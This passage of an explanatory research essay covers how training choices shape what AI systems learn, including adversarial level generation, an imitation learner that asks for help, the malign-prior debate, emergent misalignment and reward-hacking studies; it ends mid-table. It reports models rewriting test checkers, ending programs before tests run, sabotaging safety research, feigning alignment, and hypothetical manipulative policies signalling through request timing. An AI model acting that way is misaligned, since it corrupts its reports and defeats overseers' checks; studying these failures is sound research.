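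A network that learns a separate rule for each situation may have no single objective to carry over to a new situation. It might then fail less coherently than the CoinRun agent, which still got past obstacles after the coin moved. We don't know whether Muon has this effect on large models. Dragutinović and colleagues designed their tasks to expose the difference between optimizers, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD.

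### Where the architecture ends and the optimizer begins

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) also compared how much networks forgot when trained with different optimizers. The researchers trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They repeated this ten times, giving each optimizer the same starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how changes to different weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam.

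In Brown and Young's mazes, preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Pascanu and colleagues' result suggests that the optimizer could influence how long such preferences last. However, the researchers describe their experiments as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method, and remembering how to classify digits is different from keeping an objective.

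Pascanu and colleagues also raise a difficulty for anyone trying to divide the credit between architecture and optimizer. Changing how a network stores its weights can have the same effect as changing the update rule. Suppose a network uses a number θ that it computes by squaring a weight w. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to θ and η is the step size, a small step of gradient descent changes w by −2ηwg. This changes θ by about

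$$2w \times (-2\eta w g) = -4\eta\,\theta\,g$$

Storing θ directly and multiplying each of its steps by 4θ would have the same effect. In both versions, a number near zero moves slowly. At 0.01, θ moves a hundredth as fast as it would at 1, so training tends to leave many numbers close to zero. In the singular learning theory example, we treated squaring a weight as a change in the network, but we can equally well call it a change in the optimizer.

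The two descriptions still differ under random sampling, because squaring the weights changes which values of θ are likely to be drawn, while changing the update rule doesn't. Peleg and Hein's way of separating the architecture's effect from the optimizer's therefore makes sense, but only for a particular choice of weights and of the distribution they are drawn from.

### What similar accuracy leaves out

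Most of the evidence that the optimizer has only a small effect comes from ordinary test accuracy, which can't show whether a network uses one or the other of two cues that predict the same label. In the task with digits and patches, a network that used only the digit and one that used only the patch would both score 100% on new images with the usual colours. If the colours were swapped, the digit network would still score 100%, but the patch network would score 0%.

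Mingard and colleagues' comparison is harder to dismiss, because they compared individual functions, not just average scores. But a comparison on standard datasets can reveal a preference between two cues only if some inputs separate them. SGD and Bayesian sampling could agree on every image in which the digit matched the patch and still disagree when the colours were swapped.

The experiments on conflicting cues give the better evidence about proxies. In them, the choice of optimizer affected which cue the model preferred, sometimes enough to reverse the preference. They don't show that the optimizer matters more than the architecture or the data. Changing the data by making one pixel brighter was enough to change which optimizer did better. The researchers also chose tasks in which two cues competed closely. Where one cue is much easier for every optimizer to learn, changing the optimizer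 may make no difference.

### A test for reinforcement learning

All these networks learned from examples that didn't depend on their own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an optimizer could affect an agent's objective by using the same experience differently or by leading the agent to have different experiences.

An experiment on the original CoinRun levels could separate these effects. Researchers would train perhaps 20 agents with each of SGD, Adam and Muon, using the same 20 sets of starting weights for all three. They would need to tune the starting scale and step size for each optimizer, as Peleg and Hein's results show. They would compare agents at the same training return, then move the coin and count how often each agent went to it. Repeating the experiment with a fixed set of recorded episodes would remove the optimizer's influence on exploration.

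If agents trained with different optimizers differed much more than agents trained with the same one, the update rule would be affecting which proxy they learned. If agents trained with the same optimizer split into some that sought the coin and some that ran right, chance differences in training would matter too, and designers could predict only the probability of each outcome for a single training run. If nearly all 60 agents ran right, the levels and the architecture would be enough to predict the proxy, at least among these optimizers.

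Researchers could then place the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, as Langosco and colleagues did, and increase that share until each optimizer's agents began to seek the coin. If the share needed were 0.5% with one optimizer and 5% with another, designers would have to consider their choice of optimizer when deciding how many such levels to include.

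## Can training be designed so that the bias stops mattering?

If training searched for the levels where the agent did worst, designers would not have to guess how many levels with a moved coin to include. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this approach excludes harmful proxy policies whatever the learner's inductive bias. Another approach lets a learner consider bad hypotheses but makes it ask for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Both aim for a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting an ordinary learner's bias.

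### Minimising the worst-case regret

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels, so a corner-seeking mouse loses little return if the cheese is rarely away from the corner. But an adversary that could choose the mix after seeing the policy would choose only levels where the mouse misses the cheese, and the mouse's regret could be as high as 1.

Under the minimax expected regret objective, training looks for the policy that does best against such an adversary. Let G(π; Λ) be the expected regret of policy π on a mix of levels Λ. Theorem 2 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper states that if

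$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon$$

then

$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \varepsilon$$

The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. A policy can observe which level it is in and act differently in each, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret on any mix. The minimum in the first formula is therefore zero, and any policy within ε of it has regret at most ε in deployment.

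The proof assumes nothing about proxies, so it rules out the mouse that freezes when the cheese moves as well as the one that seeks the corner. It also covers every policy that meets the condition, so the learner's bias toward some of those policies can't lower the return by more than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix must meet the condition.

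Training with an imperfect adversary still limits how much a policy can lose in deployment. If the adversary always gets within η of the maximum possible regret, the limit rises from ε to ε + η.

Hidden information weakens the guarantee more. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The mouse's best strategy is to choose at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each level. Since no policy can bring the worst-case regret below 0.5, the objective stops penalising regrets of up to 0.5 in other levels. A mouse that ignored visible cheese half the time could then count as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined objective that would keep reducing regret in those other levels.

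It also matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the mouse's return. An adversary that minimises return can choose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy earns nothing there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, such mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's stock in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated mazes. The mice did badly even with the cheese in the corner. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

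### How the adversary finds levels

No practical method can search every mix of levels for every policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two approximations.

- **Domain randomization** is ordinary training. In each round, the program generates new levels from the fixed mix, runs the agent in them and updates its policy.
- **Prioritized level replay** keeps a stock of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it generates new levels from the fixed mix and estimates the agent's regret on them, without updating the policy. In others it trains the agent on levels from the stock and estimates their regret again. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the stock.
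- **ACCEL** does the same but also edits levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the new versions that have high regret.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make many variants of a distinguishing level already in the stock, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

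Both adversarial methods require the best return available in each level. The researchers tried two ways of finding it. One used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, which designers could do for almost any task. The other calculated the true maximum, which required a program that could solve the maze. In one of the three mazes, this meant comparing 21,600 orders for collecting objects.

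### Results in three mazes

In each maze, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the fixed mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the mice on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Ordinary training level | Distinguishing level | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
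| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, mice from ordinary training still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they headed for the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. So they had kept their abilities and were using them to pursue the proxy.

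The adversarial methods generally worked with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them produced mice that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret avoided the failure in all three mazes at every positive share tested, including one level in 100,000. As the theory predicts, the adversaries usually trained the mice on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the fixed mix.

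But in the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom collected many by chance, and its best past return, which the regret estimate relies on, understated what was possible. Suppose a mouse could earn 3 in such a level but has never earned more than 1. If it still earns 1, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. An ordinary level where it once earned 2.5 and now earns 2 has an estimated regret of 0.5, so the adversary chooses that level instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made the problem worse because biased estimates guided its choice of levels.

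### Why one maze needed a tenth of the share

The theorem on average return doesn't explain why ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels in two of the mazes as in the third. But it suggests checking how much pursuing the proxy lowers the score and how close training comes to the best score.

Some of the difference may come from how much reward the mouse loses by pursuing the proxy. In the dish maze, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the wrong object gets no reward. In the corner maze, a mouse that reaches the corner can still go on to find the cheese. It may therefore lose less reward by making the mistake there, which would weaken the training signal that corrects it.

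Longer training also helped a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish maze were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should bring the score closer to the best possible score. At lower shares, though, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

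The most informative experiment changed only how the mouse saw the dish. The network received its observations as a stack of grids, one of which marked the cheese. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish. With only one dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to fail.

The extra grids contained no new information and did not change the reward, the levels or which policies were optimal, so a theory based only on the objective and data would predict the same result for any number of grids. The difference must come from the learner, for which the dish was easier to use when more inputs referred to it. The adversarial methods did about equally well with any number of grids. This is good evidence that a learner's bias can matter a great deal in ordinary training and much less when an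 adversary chooses the levels.

Because the grids favoured the proxy, they don't explain why the dish maze had the lower threshold. A plausible explanation is that a mouse trained with the cheese in the corner never has to find its way anywhere else. In the dish maze, the mouse learns to reach an object wherever it is, and pursuing the cheese only requires using a different input. If this is right, first training the corner mice to reach arbitrary squares should lower their threshold.

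Whatever the cause, designers can't safely assume that a share that worked in one task will work in another. The 2% share that made the CoinRun failure much rarer would have been too small in two of these mazes.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. When the fixed mix contained no distinguishing levels, prioritized level replay could not find any. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese or change the proportions of keys and chests. In a small maze, an editor can vary everything, so designers don't have to guess the proxy. It's much harder to build a generator that covers everything an AI system might encounter in the world.

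A deceptive model would be an especially difficult case because it would behave differently from an honest one only when it concluded that training was over. An adversary could include that situation in training only by simulating it convincingly.

In another experiment, the researchers limited the distinguishing levels to those with the cheese in a region near the corner, then tested the mice with the cheese anywhere. The adversarial methods sometimes worked, while ordinary training failed for every size of region. The theorem doesn't cover these tests, because the adversary couldn't place the cheese outside the region. Some mice passed because their networks happened to generalise well, so their success still depended on inductive bias.

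The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often specify rewards badly for rare cases. This could be serious if, for example, Friedl and colleagues' engineer always passes one kind of bug. If few training questions involve that bug, ordinary training might still produce an honest system. But an adversary would find those questions, because honest answers to them score badly, and train the system on them until it copied the engineer's mistake.

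Finally, the guarantee applies only if training succeeds. Most of the adversarial methods also failed when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold, and some policies that did well in general couldn't handle particular cheese positions. The learner's bias can affect whether training reaches a low worst-case regret. Designers can look for levels where the finished policy does badly, but if their search misses the same levels the adversary missed, they will wrongly conclude that the guarantee applies.

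Adversarial training took roughly twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the adversary also had to run the agent in levels it was considering for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries. The keys-and-chests result suggests that those adversaries will also need better estimates of regret.

### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

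*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human operator, and can request that the demonstrator take over at any step. Nobody has to produce the difficult situations in advance. The environment never resets, even during training, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

The learner begins with a collection of possible policies for the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step, it then does the following:

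1. It ranks the policies by their current weight, given what the demonstrator has done so far. A policy joins the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the policies that are at least as probable.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set assigns to it. It takes the action with that probability.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose, and it updates the weights according to the choice.

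Suppose the top set contains two policies for a car. One brakes with probability 0.7 and continues with probability 0.3, while the other brakes with probability 0.2 and continues with probability 0.8. The learner brakes with probability 0.2, continues with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.5. If one policy favors swerving but the other gives it zero probability, the learner will never swerve on its own.

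As long as the true policy is in the top set, the learner never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would. A manipulative hypothesis can block an action by assigning it a low probability, which makes the learner ask for help, but it can't cause an action that the demonstrator would not have taken.

The true policy can drop out of the top set if other policies happen to predict the demonstrator better for a while. Let w be its prior weight. By a standard result about Bayesian updating, the probability that its weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. Suppose also that the learner's probabilities of asking for help add up to no more than K over a whole run. A simple version of the safety bound for any event B is then

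$$P_{\text{learner}}(B) \;\le\; e^{K}\, P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B) + \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The first term contains e<sup>K</sup> because, at a step where the learner asks with probability θ, its total probability of producing an action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. If K is 3, an event that would happen once in a million runs with the demonstrator in charge could become about 20 times as likely. If α is a thousandth of w, the second term can add as much as one in a thousand, which is much larger than 20 in a million. To reduce that term to one in a million, α has to be a millionth of w.

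*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designers have to estimate because they don't know the true policy. A very small α is safer but can make the learner ask more often, because the top set can contain up to 1/α policies and each extra policy can only lower the minimums.

The learner's bias therefore still matters, because the prior is an explicit form of that bias. Designers need a lower bound on the weight the prior gives to the right policy, though they don't need to know which wrong policies it favours. They also limit the learner's ability, since a learner that only imitates can't be expected to do much better than its demonstrator.

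### A prior that favours manipulation

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument about the universal prior gives a reason why w might be very small. The universal prior is a theoretical ideal in which hypotheses are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions of that person's data, so that the program simulating it gained weight, and change the predictions when doing so served their aims.

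Such a program might be shorter than the honest explanation, which has to specify our laws of physics and where in our universe the data come from. The simulated beings could work out which data are important, so the program wouldn't need to specify them. Its predictions would all be correct until the crucial moment, so no earlier evidence would count against it. Christiano thinks it is possible, but not probable, that the argument is correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

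That program would control a learner that follows its single most probable hypothesis, but not Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner, provided α was small enough to keep the honest hypothesis in the top set. But if the honest hypothesis is 50 bits longer than that program, it starts with a weight of at most about 2<sup>−50</sup>. Limiting the probability that it drops out of the top set to about one in a thousand requires an α of roughly 2<sup>−60</sup>, which allows a top set of up to 2<sup>60</sup> policies.

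Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that no known measure of complexity reliably excludes manipulative hypotheses. These hypotheses have to represent a goal and a plan as well as predict the world, but that doesn't necessarily make them longer than honest ones, which also have to represent goals and plans if the world contains people who have them. A short piece of added code might be enough to turn any honest hypothesis into one that behaves well until a chosen moment.

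Demski also doubts that favouring fast programs would help. Fast programs can contain sophisticated planning, since clever algorithms exist to save time. If a harmful plan requires a long calculation, a program that runs for years could do a little of it at each step.

Demski concludes that researchers should stop trying to refute individual stories about how such hypotheses might arise, and look for a general argument that excludes them. Richard Ngo replied that someone first has to give a plausible reason to expect them, because otherwise we'd be taking one possibility seriously merely because nobody had ruled it out. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case, but he still thinks concern is justified, because some manipulative policies would score well and the search might find them.

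Hubinger objected that the universal prior may have little to do with the problem. A neural network has its own inductive bias, which might favour manipulative hypotheses even if the universal prior didn't. He also thought it would be real progress to design a training process to which the specific arguments for such a bias don't apply, even without a complete proof. Demski replied that if the universal prior were safe and neural networks weren't, he would probably argue for replacing neural networks with something closer to the universal prior, though he admitted this would mean giving up a lot.

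### When asking for help is the danger

Cohen called his forum post about the imitation result *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Demski's most serious objection is that a manipulative hypothesis in the top set can still determine when the learner asks for help. It could make a self-driving car hand over control during an emergency. It might also use the timing of these requests to send a message or influence outside events.

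Cohen answers that calling a human at a bad moment does no additional harm. If a driver who suddenly took over would crash, the honest hypotheses also predict that crash, and the learner would imitate it without asking. This supports the claim that the learner does no worse than the demonstrator, but it doesn't show that the car is safe. To make the car safer, Cohen suggests warning the driver a few seconds ahead, so that the learner imitates someone who is already paying attention.

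He also argues that the timing of a request carries little information. A hypothesis that causes a request by making a wrong prediction loses its weight, so it can do this only once. One request somewhere in the first million steps conveys about 20 bits. Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent manipulator could exploit any such channel. Cohen replies that this assumption is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor estimate of the real danger, because 20 bits is far from unlimited communication.

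The algorithm allows more than one request. Suppose every honest policy is certain that the demonstrator will brake, and a manipulative policy assigns braking a probability of one half. The learner then asks for help half the time. When the demonstrator brakes, the manipulative policy loses only half its relative weight. If it starts with 10% of the total weight and α is one in a million, it can cause about 16 requests before it drops out of the top set. Their timing could convey more than 200 bits. Cohen doubts that even a billion well-timed requests could lead to human extinction, so his defence doesn't depend entirely on the limit of one. But the limit depends on α, and the small values that protect honest policies also keep manipulative ones in the top set for longer.

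Another participant in the discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, thinks some version of this approach can control manipulative hypotheses if the prior is good enough. She expects a trade-off between safety and ability. She would use the resulting system to help design a better one rather than to drive cars.

### Does the top set contain an honest hypothesis?

The safety bound assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Cohen considers this reasonable in theory for imitation, because the learner can be larger than the person it imitates. Demski thinks the assumption is unrealistic because even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible brains to consider.

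If no hypothesis is exactly right, an honest one can be eliminated by bad luck. Demski imagines a learner that imitates Sally, who has strong opinions about both flowers and butter. An honest hypothesis happens to be right about her views on flowers, while several manipulative ones happen to be right about her views on butter. If Sally is mainly concerned with butter for a while, the honest hypothesis might fall out of the top set and leave only manipulative ones, which could then agree on a harmful action.

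Cohen replies that for every lucky guess a manipulative hypothesis makes, there should be an honest hypothesis that makes the same guess. He adds that an intelligent learner should be able to combine what it knows about flowers and butter into a new hypothesis. But he concedes that a practical search might find only the manipulative version. In that case, safety would depend on the search's inductive bias, meaning which hypotheses it tends to produce.

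Neural networks make the problem harder, because training produces only one network at a time, with no list of the next-best candidates. The obvious substitute is to train many networks and ask for help when they disagree. If each had an independent 10% chance of being safe, 44 networks would give a 99% chance that at least one was. Demski points out that the chances are probably not independent, because the same training procedure tends to give similar results. Cohen thinks the task is to find a way to extract varied hypotheses from a network, rather than simply to repeat the training with more starting weights. He also thinks a few hours of failed attempts wouldn't show this to be impossible.

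The original CoinRun levels illustrate Demski's point about similar results. If 20 agents had all learned to go right, they would agree even when someone moved the coin, so none would request help. Designers would need 459 independent runs for a 99% chance of getting at least one agent that sought the coin, if one run in a hundred produced such an agent. No number of runs would be enough if the network's bias led every agent to learn to go right.

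## Which reading of their training do language models adopt?

The maze agents and small classifiers started from random weights, so their inductive biases came from the architecture, the optimizer and the task. Developers of a large language model, by contrast, first pretrain it to predict an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or with rewards. By the time fine-tuning starts, the network represents concepts such as honesty and malice, and a rule that uses one of them may need only a small change to the weights. Which rule counts as simple therefore depends largely on pretraining.

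Fine-tuning examples usually fit several rules. If the assistant in the examples always writes code with security holes, the rule might be "write insecure code" or "harm the user". A model's reading of its training is the rule that best describes its behaviour in new situations.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code they had not asked for, with no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

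Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. So the effect of the insecure answers depended on whether the user had asked for them.

Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit the examples, so the objective and data alone don't explain why training produced the broader rule. A network with random weights could not have learned to praise Nazis from Python exercises, so the link between insecure code and praise for Nazis must come from pretraining. This result favours the view that models learn rules that are simple relative to their pretraining.

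Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause broad misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. No simple rule about harm describes the recorder examples, but the model may have learned to associate odd tastes with other kinds of deviance.

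### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an explanation in which the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on pretraining text. These comparisons make the explanation more than a restatement of what the networks learned.

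A toy calculation shows how a narrow rule could be harder to learn. Suppose fine-tuning can change two numbers, g and s, which both start at zero. Here g controls a general tendency to do harm, and s controls the same tendency in coding only. On coding requests, the score for harmful output is 3g + s. The multiplier on g is larger because pretraining made the general tendency prominent. Training has to raise this score to 10.

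The smallest change that fits the coding examples is g = 3 and s = 1. Only the general tendency matters in ordinary conversation, so the score there rises to 9. A purely narrow solution, with g = 0 and s = 10, would fit the coding examples equally well, but it needs a total change of 10 (the square root of the sum of the squares), compared with about 3.2 for the broad solution. With a squared loss, gradient descent would stop at the broad solution because it is closer to the starting point.

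The example also shows that "lower loss" can mean two things. If the broad solution fits the examples better however far the weights move, the training objective itself favors it. If it fits better only for a given amount of weight movement, as here, the preference comes from the learner. Stability is closer than lower loss to what the local learning coefficient measures, since a stable solution is surrounded by many weight settings that work almost as well.

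### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that these models do not acquire a general evil character. They fine-tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for 822 everyday prompts. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts.

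After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before calculating these correlations, and they chose the best layer of each network. Both choices make the relation look stronger than it would for single prompts, although it held across many layers.

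Format also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. Models trained on different data also changed in different ways. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice shifted Olmo's activations in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77 out of a possible 1. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04.

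Li and colleagues then tried to correct the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model, rather than its own, raised the rate to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if both models had learned to be evil in the same way.

Their evidence against an evil persona is weaker. They told the original models to act evil and found that, on average over four models, distance no longer predicted harmfulness. But results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the test didn't separate the two explanations for that model.

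The distance account still relies on pretraining, because it uses the original model's activations. It conflicts only with the claim that the simple rule is a single concept of evil shared by every dataset. However, adding a random token (a word or piece of a word) to the end of a prompt could greatly change how harmful the answer was, and distance did not predict these changes.

Other researchers doubt that the models learn a new rule. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so older behaviour returns. But if any fine-tuning did this, the control with secure code should have had a similar effect, so this proposal needs a reason why insecure code and unpopular tastes erode safety training when their controls don't.

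The phenomenon may also be less robust than it first appeared. In experiments reported in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

These accounts are hard to compare because each rests on different models, data and training methods. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with a single procedure, using 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour. Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind, such as deception or discrimination. A theory that correctly predicts the overall rate could therefore still be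 wrong about what a model has learned.

### Reward hacking with and without permission

The models trained on insecure code learned from a fixed set of examples, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, on coding tasks where a model could get the reward by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. When the system prompt, a standing instruction before each task, described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

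Cheating earned the same reward with or without permission, so the reward can't explain why only one group of models became broadly misaligned. Permission changed what the cheating meant, just as the educational requests changed what writing insecure code meant. A model that has read a lot about rules and cheating could distinguish an authorised exploit from a forbidden one, so this result also supports measuring simplicity relative to what a model learned in pretraining.

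Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could pass only by cheating, such as by ending the program before the tests ran, and its cheating rate rose to nearly 100%. The cheating models also did worse on evaluations of broader misconduct, such as whether they would frame a colleague for a violation. Adding a prompt describing reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case" reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

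One replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny averaged over five runs per condition, so their own result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit may depend on the model or the tasks.

They also tried giving the model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of the four highest scores all coming from the runs with them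 would be 1 in 126.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misalignment. In another test, documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical views led the cheating models to express those views, so training on documents could add a new association even though it had failed to override an old one. The documents also made models learn to cheat sooner, so more of their training consisted of cheating, which may have contributed to the higher scores.

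This experiment supports the view that the course of training matters, because an earlier stage changed what the model learned in the later stage. But developers who relied on the model's statements about cheating would have predicted the wrong change.

### A few examples before the reward

Earlier training can also determine whether a model finds the cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave small models an arithmetic puzzle and a program to check the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, replace it with an easier one, or rewrite the checker to accept any answer. All three earned full reward, but the researchers could verify by calculation whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

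Only two of eight models learned to cheat from the reward alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, including the about 1.2% that passed by cheating.

After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning, under the same reward that had not made them cheat before. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. Unlike the agent in Turner's StarCraft example, these models didn't have to find the glitch by chance, because they had already seen it in o4-mini's solutions.

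Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, changed the puzzle's target number every time. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do it. Comparing two models of different sizes can't establish that, but the rise in cheating within the same model is good evidence of how its behavior changed during training.

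### Inoculation

An inoculation prompt requests or permits a fault during training so that the model shows less of it later. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in English when that instruction was absent, but still often used capitals.

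The answers were identical in both cases, and Spanish and capitals always appeared together. The prompt alone determined which habit the model carried over to new conversations. Similarly, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviours. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the fault had no such effect.

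Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the training answer a high probability. If a prompt raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 90%, the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves little pressure to make the model speak Spanish in general.

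To test this, researchers first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. The effect of a prompt in training thus depends on what the model learned before. This fits both the view based on simplicity relative to earlier learning and the view based on the course of training.

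Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a case that closely resembles CoinRun. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The model could use the mention of ambiance as a proxy for a good review. The researchers reversed this relation in the test data.

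A training prompt that said to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Prompts about a different feature, such as shoe size, did much worse. So designers have to know the proxy, or at least describe it well enough. In CoinRun, they would have to know about "go right" before anyone moved the coin, and if they knew that, they could move the coin during training instead.

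In four of five comparisons, prompts that produced more of the fault before training also inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was a version of Qwen that had not been trained to follow instructions. No prompt made it cheat on coding problems before training, but some prompts still prevented it from learning to cheat. Those prompts may have raised the probability of cheating too little for any to appear in the samples. If not, reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation.

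Small changes in wording can also matter. In a task on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same instruction beginning with "Respond". One could not have predicted this from the reward or the meaning of the task.

### Misbehaviour behind triggers

A model that passes the usual tests may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that seemed to have avoided or recovered from emergent misalignment, using prompts that resembled the models' training data. The prompts in the first three rows of the table did this by asking the model to fill in a template and write the answer as a piece of Python text. Those in the last row did it by saying that the question was for a class.

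| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
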